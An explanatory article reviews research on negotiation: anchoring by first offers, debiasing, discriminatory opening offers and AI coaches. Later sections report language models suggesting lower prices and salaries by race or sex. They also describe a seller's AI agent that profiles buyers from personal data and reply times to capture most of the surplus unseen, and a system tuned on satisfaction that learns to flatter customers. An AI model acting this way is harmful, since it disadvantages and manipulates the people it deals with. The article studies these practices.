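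However, a meta-analysis of the door-in-the-face technique's first 35 years found that it made people more likely to say yes but had no statistically significant effect on whether they followed through, according to Medical Xpress' *Famous 'door-in-the-face' persuasion strategy results in verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (2012). The correlation with actual behaviour was only 0.126. A piano buyer who agrees to $850 after hearing $1,400 might likewise never come back with the money, unless they pay on the spot. Harvard's Program on Negotiation also warns, in *The Door in the Face Technique*, that the tactic may become less effective over time if people detect it.

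### Resentment and satisfaction in the same negotiation

People who receive ambitious first offers report lower subjective value, by 0.40 standard deviations on average. This seems to conflict with the idea that an inflated opening offer can leave people satisfied, but the studies make different comparisons.

| Evidence | What differed between groups | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrowsky and colleagues' meta-analysis | Ambitious or moderate opening from the other side | Lower subjective value after an ambitious opening |
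| Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments | Size of the opening, with ratings before any bargaining | Lower subjective value after higher openings |
| Rug scenario | Own offer accepted at once or after haggling, at the same price | Lower satisfaction when accepted at once |
| Kwon and Weingart | Immediate, gradual or delayed concessions | Satisfaction with the other party depended on timing |
| *Acknowledging The Other Side In Negotiation* | Concession with or without credit to the recipient | More liking and acceptance with credit |
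| Genschow and colleagues | Small request with or without an earlier refusal of a large one | More agreement after the refusal; a measure of compliance, not satisfaction |

Petrowsky and colleagues' results compare openings, while the research on concessions concerns what happens afterwards, so both can be true.

In an invented example, buyers rate sellers out of 10. A seller who opens moderately gets 6 if she then refuses to move and 8 if she makes concessions. A seller who opens extremely gets 3 if she refuses to move and 7 if she makes concessions. The extreme opening lowers the average rating from 7 to 5, as in the meta-analysis. But concessions after an extreme opening raise the rating by 4 points, and the buyers who receive them are happier than buyers whose seller opened moderately and refused to move.

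We don't know whether real ratings look like this. The best test would compare an extreme opening followed by large concessions with a moderate opening followed by small ones, with both ending at the same price. None of the comparisons in the table does that. The rug scenario comes closest because it holds the price constant, but the participant makes the first offer, so it doesn't show that people enjoy being asked for $1,400.

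Oesch and Galinsky report that people who open with more extreme offers get better results but feel worse about them, perhaps because they measure the final price against their own opening offer and see each concession as a loss. If the piano seller opens at $1,400 and settles at $850, she gets $250 of the $400 surplus, but she may feel that she lost $550 and the buyer may feel that he won it.

### Satisfaction as a measure of price

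A satisfied counterpart is therefore weak evidence of a fair price. Suppose half of a company's customers get a good price, and 80% of them report being satisfied, compared with 70% of the customers who get a bad one. If a customer reports being satisfied, the chance that they got a good price is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

Before the survey, it was 50%. The figures are invented, but the two satisfaction rates could easily be this close when customers don't know what others paid. In a marketplace experiment by the AI company Anthropic, for example, people rated their deals as similarly fair even though some had got worse prices.

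Satisfaction is more informative when people can compare their deal with others, as the sellers in Maaravi and colleagues' plant exercise did when they judged themselves against their classmates. A piano buyer may look up recent sales on his way home and feel worse about the price he paid. A survey taken at the moment of agreement would miss that change.

Satisfaction scores alone can't show that a negotiating system, whether a sales team or an AI agent, treats people fairly on price. If a company adjusts its system to raise both prices and satisfaction scores, the system may start inflating its opening prices, conceding in small steps and congratulating customers on their bargaining.

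A better check is to compare what similar customers pay for the same thing, or to run test negotiations in which the company sets both reservation prices, so it can calculate how the surplus was divided. Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it predicts whether people want to negotiate with the same party again, but a happy repeat customer may be overpaying.

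## Whether experience, preparation and training protect negotiators

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether people who value houses for a living could ignore a misleading list price. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Scott Plous, describes the study. Dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, each spent twenty minutes looking round a house. They also received a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including details of nearby houses that were for sale or had recently sold. The packets differed only in the list price, which ranged from 11–12% below the house's appraised value to 11–12% above it.

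The table shows the agents' average answers for a house that an appraiser had valued at $135,000.

| List price | Estimated appraisal | Reasonable price to pay | Lowest offer they would accept as the seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,454 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $123,209 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $124,653 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $127,318 | $123,818 |

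Agents who saw the highest list price valued the house $14,550 higher than those who saw the lowest. Their reservation price, the lowest offer they would accept, was $12,682 higher. But when the researchers asked agents for the three main considerations behind these judgements, only one in ten mentioned the list price.

Researchers often use an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. An index of 0% means the anchor had no effect, and 100% means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the estimated appraisals, the index is 14,550 / 30,000, or about 49%. However, most of the change came from the lowest list price. Between $129,900 and $149,900, the index is only 10%, so the overall figure greatly understates how well these agents resisted an inflated price.

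Northcraft and Neale also tested business students. A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), which summarises Daniel Kahneman's account of the research, gives an anchoring index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The agents insisted that the list price hadn't influenced them, while the students admitted that it had.

### Later studies of professionals

Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a larger gap, with an index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for undergraduates. They suggest that the students deliberately relied on the list price because they had no idea what the house was worth. If so, experience helped the agents mainly by giving them another basis for judging the house's value.

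Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, asked 170 Polish property professionals to value a flat from a short description. Five experts who saw no price had valued it at 217,000 zloty on average. Professionals who saw a proposed price of 139,000 zloty gave an average of 195,882, and those who saw 295,000 gave 267,508. The difference between these two averages was 46% of the difference between the proposed prices, a measure called the anchoring index.

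Kazak and colleagues conclude that years of experience made no difference, but their test couldn't really show this. They tested whether valuations rose or fell with experience, combining people who had seen the low price with people who had seen the high one. If experienced people had been less anchored, their valuations would have been higher after the low price and lower after the high one, and these differences could have cancelled out. A better test would compare the gap between the low-price and high-price groups among newcomers with the same gap among veterans. The errors varied most among people with five years' experience or less, which hints that experience may help a little.

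Some numbers influence professionals less. Orr and Guthrie describe a study in which insurance professionals advised on settling a claim after a car accident. The most they would recommend paying averaged $51,111 when the policy limit was $150,000 and $79,352 when it was $500,000. The index was only 8%, and another experiment with insurers found no significant effect. A policy limit is weak evidence of what an injury is worth, so insurers had less reason to use it than an estate agent has to use a list price.

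These studies measured judgements, not negotiated prices. For negotiations, Orr and Guthrie found a correlation between the opening number and the outcome of 0.37 among experienced negotiators and 0.51 among novices. The 0.37 figure is doubtful because their table lists only two studies with experienced participants, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and any average of those would be at least 0.39.

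They probably swapped two rows of the table. Elsewhere they describe the participants in the 0.78 study as MBA students and cite a different study, with a correlation of 0.30, for its mid-level managers. Averaging 0.30 and 0.39 gives about 0.35, close to the published figure. But both of those studies also gave some negotiators information about the other side, so the lower correlation may have little to do with experience.

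There is better evidence that information helps. The correlation was 0.38 when negotiators knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs or alternatives, and 0.54 when the opening number was the only prominent price. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.25 to 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.60), but a direct comparison gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. The studies differed in other ways, so information may not explain the whole gap.

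### Why warnings do little

Orr and Guthrie report that telling people about anchoring doesn't reduce it, and that concentrating harder doesn't seem to help either. Even absurd numbers have an effect. In an experiment described in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, asking people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees raised their estimates about as much as a more plausible number did.

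A professional duty to ignore a number may not prevent it from influencing a decision. In a study that Orr and Guthrie describe, American trial judges read about a man injured in a road accident and decided how much to award him. Some learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, while others learned only that he wanted a lot of money. Courts don't admit such demands as evidence, so the judges should have disregarded the figure. Those who saw it awarded an average of $2.21 million, compared with $808,000 for the others. The median rose less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference in averages.

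A buyer who has been warned about anchoring still finds it difficult to correct for. He may know that an opening price of $1,400 for a piano could raise his estimate, but not by how much, because he can't know what he would have thought without hearing it. The more promising defences give him something specific to think about instead.

### Thinking about a different number

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) tested three thinking tasks, one in each experiment. Before receiving a first offer, negotiators thought about the other side's alternatives, the other side's reservation price or their own target. All three tasks removed the advantage of making the first offer, and the results held both face to face and by email.

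Resisting an anchor depends partly on which number the negotiator thinks about. Oesch and Galinsky report that thinking about one's own alternatives, or about the other side's target, did not remove the anchor's effect. In the piano sale, the buyer's own alternative, the shop's $1,000 price, makes a high opening offer seem more reasonable, while the seller's alternative, the dealer's $600 offer, makes it seem less so. The buyer should still use the shop's price to decide when to leave, but it is a poor guide to what he should hope to pay.

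The claim that these tasks eliminate the effect is probably too strong. In Orr and Guthrie's tables, first offers and final prices had correlations of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.34 in the groups that did the tasks. In the control groups, first offers explained more than half of the variance in final prices, which implies a correlation above 0.7. So the tasks seem to have helped a lot, but each group had only 16 to 20 results. With 19 results, a correlation of 0.30 has a confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.66, so the remaining effect could be zero or large.

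### Considering the opposite

Another defence, called considering the opposite, is to list reasons why a first judgement might be wrong. The Program on Negotiation explains that a low price led car mechanics to think about worn belts and a faulty clutch rather than the car's low mileage. Considering the opposite would mean listing the car's good points as well. A piano buyer who hears $1,400 would list reasons why the piano is worth less, such as the scratched lid, the cost of moving it or the age of the strings.

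Orr and Guthrie call considering arguments against the anchor the most successful purely mental strategy for resisting it, but say that such strategies offer only limited protection. For one study that gave car mechanics and dealers counterarguments, they still report a correlation of 0.39 between the anchor and the outcome.

The usual explanation is that the technique counteracts selective accessibility, the tendency to recall facts that fit the anchor. Later experiments have cast doubt on that theory, but the technique could still work because a buyer who has listed the piano's faults can cite them when the seller asks why his offer is so low.

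In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous recommends a similar exercise, in which a buyer looking at an overpriced house imagines what it would seem worth if the asking price had been surprisingly low. The exercise takes only a minute, but Plous doesn't report a test of it.

### Looking up market prices

Orr and Guthrie think that changing the information a negotiator uses is more promising than changing how the negotiator thinks. They advise looking up what similar houses or cars have sold for, or what courts have awarded in similar cases, and using those figures to estimate a value. This would protect a buyer even if he did nothing to counter anchoring directly, because he would have his own good estimate.

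The main reason for caution is that the list price affected the Tucson agents even though their packets included details of recent nearby sales. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, likewise found that negotiators familiar with property often gave too little weight to price data that was hard to use and based their expectations on the asking price.

The order in which a negotiator gets information may therefore matter. A buyer who finds that three similar pianos sold for $750, $800 and $880 can write down the average, $810, before asking the seller's price. If he does the research after hearing an asking price of $1,400, he may look for expensive pianos to compare it with. The effect of order is only inferred from the agents' behavior, since they saw the list price and the comparable sales together.

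Kazak and colleagues recommend using several reference points, such as past sales and independent valuations, but describe the results of efforts to reduce anchoring as mixed. More numbers don't always help. In five studies, *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* found that people with several alternatives made less ambitious first offers and got worse deals than people with one. The extra alternatives lowered their estimates of both sides' reservation prices. If the piano seller has offers of $600, $500 and $450, she would be wise to ignore the last two, because she would never accept them over the first.

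A negotiator can also hire someone who already knows the market. Orr and Guthrie recommend lawyers, partly because they found experts less susceptible to anchoring. The evidence for that is weak, as explained above, but a lawyer who has settled many similar claims will know how much such claims usually settle for. The lawyer's fee would be too high for a small deal, such as the sale of a piano.

### Opening first or countering ambitiously

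A buyer who makes the first offer can't be anchored by the seller's, but he needs to know enough to choose a good number. Columbia Business School quotes Galinsky as saying that negotiators in a weak position overcame their lack of power by making the first offer. Oesch and Galinsky report that people with poor alternatives are less likely to make one, which means those who might benefit most may rarely try it.

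Anxiety can also weaken a first offer. In an experiment by Maaravi and Heller, 111 people imagined buying or selling an old car. The buyers' only alternative was to buy parts for $3,700. On average, buyers said they would open at $1,415 and sellers said they would ask for $1,711, so most buyers had something to gain by going first. But the gap was only about $107 among the most anxious participants, compared with $366 among the least anxious. An anxious buyer who opens near the price the seller would have asked loses the chance to bargain that price down.

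This difference just missed statistical significance in the first experiment (*p* = 0.055), but a second experiment found a similar and significant effect for buyers with poor alternatives. Nobody bargained in either experiment, so the results don't show what the buyers would have paid.

If the seller has already named a price, the buyer can answer with an equally ambitious counteroffer, which also moves the midpoint back in the buyer's favour. Orr and Guthrie cite a study of a simulated plant sale in which the buyer always made the first offer. That offer had a correlation of 0.63 with the final price, so it accounted for about 40% of the variance. Adding the seller's first counteroffer raised this to 57.6%. This suggests that the counteroffer matters too, although sellers who made ambitious counteroffers may also have bargained harder afterwards.

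A counteroffer protects the buyer best if he chose it before hearing the seller's price, because that price may raise any counteroffer he chooses afterwards. An ambitious counteroffer can also offend the seller or lead to an impasse. Thinking privately about the seller's alternatives does not carry these risks.

### Training and AI coaches

Maaravi and colleagues found that a few sentences of advice about anchoring immediately changed how buyers negotiated. But the advice taught buyers both to open with an extreme offer and to ignore the seller's numbers, so we can't tell whether the advice to ignore the numbers helped.

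These experiments also don't show how long a lesson lasts. Galinsky and Mussweiler's tasks were part of the negotiation, so they tested the effect of doing the exercise, not whether people remember to do it a month later. Professional experience gives people little feedback on anchoring. An estate agent who values a house at $128,000 never finds out what value she would have given if the list price had been lower. A short checklist to use before each negotiation therefore seems more reliable than a single class.

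AI assistants could provide such a checklist, and researchers have begun to test them as coaches. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), Duddu, Min and colleagues tested Trucey, a coach they built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It gives advice in stages, then plays the user's boss so the user can practise a difficult conversation, such as asking for time off. In a preregistered experiment, 134 people used Trucey, 66 used ChatGPT and 67 read a handbook on negotiation.

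Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT did, though the difference was small (0.23 standard deviations). The handbook scored higher than either AI tool on usability and on how empowered people felt. In interviews with 15 participants, they liked being able to rehearse but often found the AI's advice wordy and fragmented. With the handbook, they could look through the whole text and return to the parts they needed.

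Reflecting later on the experiment in *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) argue that preparing for a negotiation involves going back and forth, while a chatbot leads people through it in sequence. They recommend giving users an overview first, then step-by-step advice, and finally a rehearsal. *Not My Truce* (2026) examines how personality affects the way people use AI coaching and how useful they find it.

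None of this research measured anchoring or the terms people obtained. Reducing fear might still help, since anxious buyers tend to make less ambitious first offers, but buyers can bargain harder and still be just as anchored. Suppose uncoached buyers answer an opening of $950 with $650 and an opening of $1,400 with $750. If coached buyers answer with $600 and $700, coaching has lowered both offers by $50, but the higher opening still raises their offer by $100. If they answer both openings with $600, coaching has removed the anchoring effect. A good trial would randomly assign both the coaching and the opening price, then compare how much the higher opening raises the offers of coached and uncoached buyers.

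An assistant could also introduce a new anchor by suggesting a price. This would help a buyer if the price came from recent sales, but not if the assistant guessed it or started from the seller's figure. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to ask an assistant what similar pianos sell for before showing it the seller's advertisement.

### With and without outside information

Before asking the price of a piano, an untrained buyer can take a few minutes to write down the most he would pay, the price he hopes for and his first offer. If the seller then says $1,400, he can ask himself what she would do if he left, think of reasons why the piano is worth less and make the offer he has already chosen. The best evidence is for thinking about the price he hopes for or about her alternatives, though it comes from small experiments.

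He can't learn what pianos sell for from these exercises. If he has no idea, his guesses about a good target and the seller's alternatives may start from $1,400. He should then get recent sale prices or the opinion of someone like a piano technician before he names a number. If he asks a technician, he shouldn't mention the seller's price until he has heard the valuation.

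## Which groups are given harsher opening offers

Sellers can quote two equally well-prepared buyers different opening prices for the same thing. A buyer can rarely detect this, because sellers don't reveal what they asked others to pay. Researchers test for it with audit studies, in which they train people from different groups to follow the same bargaining script and compare the offers each group receives.

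### New cars in Chicago

Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership separately to bargain for the same model, and one of them was always a white man. All the testers were between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. They told the dealer they didn't need a loan. The testers didn't know the study was about discrimination.

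Each tester got a first offer from the dealer and countered with the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealership. Testers then split the difference at some dealerships and raised their offers by a fixed rule at others. They stopped when the dealer accepted an offer or refused to continue, and nobody bought a car. The table shows the average profit dealers would have made on their offers.

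| Testers | Negotiations | Profit at first offer | Profit at final offer | Dealer's concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | $455 |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $471 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $362 |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $289 |

Dealers' first offers would have earned them $935 more from Black men than from white men, and $318 more from Black women than from white men. The difference between white women and white men was not statistically significant. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man was better than the final offer the other tester got after bargaining.

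Only five of the testers were Black men, so something else about those five could have influenced the dealers. Ayres (1995) also describes an earlier Chicago test in which dealers asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and asked Black men for more than twice the white men's markup. Black buyers got worse offers in both tests, but the worst offers went to Black women in the earlier test and Black men in the later one.

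It is also unclear how much these offers affect what people pay. In the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, average new-car prices did not differ significantly between white and minority buyers, although Black buyers' prices varied more. Real buyers can respond to a high offer by bargaining harder or going elsewhere, which the scripted testers could not do.

### Dislike and beliefs

A seller may dislike dealing with a group and demand extra money for doing so, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or he may use a buyer's group to guess what she knows or will pay, which they call statistical discrimination. This requires no hostility, and the guess may be wrong.

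A group can get higher offers even if its members would pay less on average. Suppose every buyer in group A would accept a markup of up to $600. In group B, 20% would accept up to $2,500 and the rest only up to $100, an average of $580. A dealer who makes each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer should ask group A for $600 and group B for $2,500. The higher offer earns him an average of $500 per buyer in group B, compared with $100 if he asks for $100. Ayres and Siegelman note that some dealerships may earn up to half their profits from a tenth of their sales, so dealers may have reason to look for the few buyers who would accept a high markup.

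The Chicago data give little support to the idea that salespeople made harsher offers mainly out of dislike. Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships or with Black salespeople, though the sample included few of either. Salespeople also spent slightly less time with white men than with the other testers, which would be odd if they wanted to avoid the others. But salespeople did make hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4% of the tests.

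Somewhat more evidence supports an explanation based on dealers' beliefs about buyers. Dealers opened at the full sticker price with only 9% of white male testers and 29% of the others. They may have expected white men to know that the price was negotiable. In a survey that Ayres and Siegelman cite, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents thought it was not negotiable. But Black testers got no better offers at suburban dealerships, where their long journey should have shown that they were willing to shop around. Ayres and Siegelman conclude that beliefs may explain the gap but that the data don't strongly support any single theory.

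A better test is to give the seller more information about what a buyer will pay. This should shrink the gap if it comes from the seller's guess about that amount, but not if it comes from dislike.

### Taxi fares and car repairs

Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in bargaining outcomes*, compared how taxi drivers bargained with male and female passengers in Lima, Peru, where each fare is negotiated. In the first experiment, trained passengers named a maximum fare and kept repeating it, so only the driver could change his price. The drivers, all men, quoted higher fares to male passengers than to female passengers. They also refused male passengers more often, and the men's final fares were higher.

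The drivers may have thought that men would pay more, or they may have resented hard bargaining from another man. In a second experiment designed to separate these explanations, passengers asked one driver for his price, visibly turned him down and walked to a taxi waiting behind. Someone who badly needs a ride is less likely to do this, so the next driver could infer that the passenger would not pay much.

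The gap disappeared with the drivers of the waiting taxis, who quoted men and women the same fares and refused them equally often. They treated men better than the first driver had, and women the same. This is good evidence that the gap came from drivers' beliefs about passengers, because a driver who disliked bargaining with men would still have disliked it.

Information also removed a gap in car repair quotes that had disadvantaged women. In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2013) had men and women phone repair shops for quotes. According to F&I Magazine's *Women Better Negotiators Than Men, Study Concludes*, the job was replacing the radiator of a 2003 Toyota Camry, and the market price was $365. Shops quoted women more than men when callers seemed not to know the market price, but not when callers mentioned a price they expected to pay. Shops were also more likely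 to lower the price when a woman asked than when a man did.

The repair study is weaker evidence than the taxi study against dislike as the explanation. A mechanic who disliked women could overcharge a woman who didn't know the price, but he would expect a woman who did know it to call another shop. Naming a price is also risky, because Busse and colleagues found that shops quoted more to callers who said they expected to pay more.

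Other experiments also suggest that beliefs about a group lead to harsher offers. List (2004), in *The Nature and Extent of Discrimination in the Marketplace*, studied sports-card trading with more than 1,100 participants. Minorities received worse first and final offers, which he attributed to statistical discrimination. Part of his evidence came from a separate game in which traders decided how much money to give away. Castillo and colleagues question that part because people may discriminate more under the time pressure of a real market. They also cite a study by Gneezy and others in which disabled drivers stopped getting worse treatment once they said they would look at other options.

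### How a gap in openings reaches the price

Suppose the piano seller asks one buyer for $950 and another for $1,250. Both counter with $650, and she splits the difference with each, so they pay $800 and $950. The second buyer pays $150 more because the opening price was $300 higher. The gap would be wider if the higher opening also raised the second buyer's counteroffer.

In Chicago, bargaining widened the gap between dealers' profits on offers to Black men and to white men from about $940 in the initial offers to $1,101 in the final ones. Dealers gave up 45% of their initial profit with white men but only 15% with Black men. The testers' first counteroffer would have left the dealer with no profit, so splitting the difference immediately would have left a profit of about $509 from white men and $977 from Black men, a gap of about $470.

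These differences in concessions were not statistically significant. When Ayres and Siegelman compared testers at the same dealership, the gap for Black men was about $1,060 in both first and final offers. Still, an audit that compares only opening offers could miss discrimination in how readily the seller concedes.

### Job offers

Employers also make different opening offers to men and women. Harvard Business Review's *Pay Inequality Starts at the Initial Offer* (2026) describes an analysis of 738,000 initial salary offers in the United States. Women's offers were 5.5% lower on average, even after the analysis controlled for qualifications and job features. If an employer offers a man $100,000 and a woman $94,500, and both ask for $120,000 and split the difference, she will earn $2,750 less.

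*Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do* (Tadjfar and Wang, 2025) found no gap in base salary between male and female MIT graduates with the same employer and occupation. But women received smaller signing bonuses and less equity, although they negotiated as often and as successfully as men.

In a laboratory salary negotiation in *Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men Do* (Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh, 2025), women asked for less than men and were more accommodating. They were more likely to reach agreement, but at lower salaries.

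Information about individuals doesn't always reduce discrimination. *On the Basis of Leverage*, which also uses more than 700,000 salary offers, reports that the gap between men's and women's offers narrowed when employers could no longer see past salaries. The theory of statistical discrimination predicts the opposite, because an employer who knows less about a candidate should rely more on her group. The gap may have narrowed because women's past salaries were already too low, and employers who used them had been carrying the old gap into new offers.

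### Numbers suggested by language models

People now ask language models what to offer or what salary to request, and the answer can depend on the group someone belongs to. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 to suggest an opening offer for a bicycle and changed only the seller's name. The table shows the average offer GPT-4 suggested for names that Americans associate with each group.

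| What GPT-4 knew about the bicycle | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $226 | $81 | $86 | $61 |
| Make, model and year | $351 | $332 | $340 | $336 |
| Also a $500 valuation | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |

A low opening offer from the buyer hurts the seller. If a white man and a Black man each asked for $300 and split the difference with the buyer's opening offer, they would get $263 and $193 respectively. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and PaLM 2 produced broadly similar gaps.

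Including a valuation nearly removed the differences, much as naming an expected price did with repair shops. It worked less well for a car valued at $15,000, where offers to sellers with Black names still averaged $146 less. When the prompt described a house without giving its value, suggested offers were about $27,000 lower for sellers with Black names, although they had been slightly higher for those sellers without the description. Some of GPT-4's responses included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

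Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B what salary a job applicant in Denver should request as an opening offer. The prompt stated the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and 28% of the comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. Women often got lower suggestions than men, and refugees mostly got lower ones than expatriates. Few people state these details when they ask for advice, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have them.

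A model can also infer someone's group from what they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed real conversations from 1,396 people before questions about salary. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both suggested lower salaries to non-White users, though the largest gap was only a little over $400. Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so either could have affected the answers.

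*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports much larger gaps. Born and colleagues sent 80,000 queries to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using names and pronouns to indicate the candidate's sex. All four models recommended higher target salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. If a man and a woman each opened with the figure Claude recommended for them, got the same counteroffer and split the difference, the woman would earn nearly $8,000 a year less.

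Llama models therefore favoured women in one study and men in the other. The studies tested different versions of Llama, but they also used different cues to gender. A company that tests its model only with names may not learn how the model treats the same group when it infers the group from conversation.

Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things to negotiate. The models gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher priority for men. These differences could matter as much as the salary figure, since Tadjfar and Wang found that women were offered less equity and lower bonuses.

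The models may be reproducing real average differences in what men and women want. Born and colleagues argue that this would still be statistical discrimination, because the candidates hadn't stated their own preferences. The study didn't test whether people follow the models' advice, so how the advice affects salaries is unknown.

### Hiding the buyer's group

*Private Again* (2026) argues that a buyer's AI agent could prevent discrimination by keeping the buyer anonymous, since a seller can't treat groups differently without knowing who belongs to them. The paper also acknowledges, in its full title, that anonymity would make discrimination harder to prove.

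Anonymity would not help everyone. If Lima's drivers couldn't tell men from women, they might quote everyone a fare between those they now quote men and women, so men would pay less and women more. The agent would also have to be careful about passing on the buyer's own words, because the seller's language model might infer the buyer's group from them.

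## Opening offers set from predictions about the individual

A buyer's sex or race is a crude guide to what they will pay, because people in the same group differ so much. A seller with data on an individual buyer can guess that buyer's reservation price more accurately and choose an opening offer to match.

### Estimating one buyer's limit

Suppose the woman with the piano sells it through an online marketplace, and the marketplace's AI agent bargains for her. The agent starts from $850, the average price buyers have paid for similar pianos, and raises its estimate to $1,000 based on what the marketplace knows about this buyer.

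| Information about the buyer | Adjustment |
| --- | --- |
| He usually buys the more expensive version of things | +$70 |
| His delivery address is in a wealthy area | +$40 |
| He uses a new, high-end phone | +$10 |
| He has searched for this make of piano six times this week | +$30 |

A statistical model could learn adjustments like these from records of which customers bought at which prices. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described commercial tools that collect such data, including a shopper's location, device, past purchases and mouse movements. They gave a hypothetical example in which a company guesses how much price matters to a shopper who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive.

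The most useful data concern the buyer's alternatives, since his reservation price depends on them. If the agent can see that he has looked at the $1,000 piano across town, it has little need for data about his phone. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a ride-hailing company that charges someone more because they don't have a competitor's app installed.

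Earlier offers also help predict how much the buyer will pay. Freyberger and Larsen used them to put limits on what eBay users privately thought an item was worth. If the buyer offered $820 for a similar piano last month, he was presumably willing to pay at least that. If he walked away from a final price of $1,100, he presumably valued it at less. A refusal followed by a counteroffer is less informative, because he may just have hoped for a better price.

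These limits are often too wide to be very useful on their own. When Freyberger and Larsen assumed only that people accept and refuse offers rationally, they couldn't rule out either that every failed negotiation had a bargaining zone or that none did. They narrowed the limits by adding assumptions, for example that people who value an item more tend to make higher offers.

### What reply times reveal

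People can also give away their limits by how long they take to answer an offer. We would expect a seller to refuse a hopeless offer quickly but think longer about one that is nearly good enough. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* tested this with 1.02 million eBay exchanges. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time sellers took to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from almost nothing to 70%, the median time they took to refuse rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8 hours. Sellers who had been slow to refuse a first offer were also more likely to accept the second, even after the analysis controlled for its size.

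Differences between sellers or items could have produced those patterns, so the researchers also measured reply times in their field experiment, where they made all 3,586 offers themselves. The offers were for collectible trading cards, most worth about $10 to $20, and sellers refused 644 offers.

Sellers accepted higher offers faster, as expected. They also took longer to refuse higher offers, by about as much as in the larger dataset, but there were so few refusals that the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.29). The difference became statistically significant when the researchers counted expired offers as the slowest refusals.

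This is good evidence that behaviour reveals private limits, but the evidence is strongest for acceptances, which are the least useful to a bargainer because they end the negotiation. The time taken to refuse is also a poor guide to any one person. A slow refusal may mean that the seller was tempted, or only that they were unavailable. Among 1,127 sellers with enough data to analyse separately, 69% accepted higher offers faster, but only 53% refused them more slowly.

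Buyers also revealed information through how long they took to respond. Those who refused a seller's counteroffer took about 3 hours when the seller had closed a tenth of the gap between the list price and the buyer's offer, and up to 5.6 hours when the seller had conceded more. An agent selling the piano could treat a slow refusal of $1,050 as a sign that the buyer's limit is not far below that.

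Few people on eBay seem to use the information in reply times. A slow refusal gives a buyer reason to try again with a slightly higher offer, but buyers were less likely to make a second offer after a slow refusal than after a quick one. Software could easily record every reply time and combine it with other data. A person can defend against this by setting a limit beforehand or by waiting the same length of time before every reply.

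### From an estimate to an opening price

The agent predicts that the piano buyer will pay at most $1,000, so it aims for $950 to leave some room for error. It expects him to counter with $600 and then split the difference. The opening price that puts the midpoint on target is

opening = 2 × target − expected counteroffer = 2 × 950 − 600 = $1,300

For a buyer with a predicted limit of $800, a target of $750 and an expected counteroffer of $500, the same formula gives an opening of $1,000. Both buyers meet the agent halfway, but one pays $200 more for the same piano. If the predictions are right, each keeps only $50 of the surplus, and neither can tell this from his own negotiation. On eBay, by contrast, a buyer who opens at 80% of the list price because that works best on average uses no knowledge of the particular seller.

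The agent also has to predict how the opening price will change the counteroffer. If the buyer always counters with half the asking price, the agent should open at about $1,267, because the buyer would counter with $633 and the midpoint would again be $950. Any error in predicting the counteroffer moves the midpoint by half the error. If the buyer answers $1,300 with $500 instead of $600, the midpoint falls from $950 to $900.

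The plan's main weakness is that $1,300 is an extreme opening offer, $300 above the buyer's predicted limit. His $600 counteroffer would be only 46% of that, and people split the difference less often when the first two offers are that far apart. The agent could open lower and still reach $950 if it conceded more slowly than the buyer.

### When the prediction is wrong

If the buyer's true limit is $900, he can't accept the $950 midpoint. If he leaves, the seller gets $600 from the dealer, up to $300 less than she could have got from the buyer. If his limit is $1,200, she sells to him for $950, up to $250 less than he would have paid.

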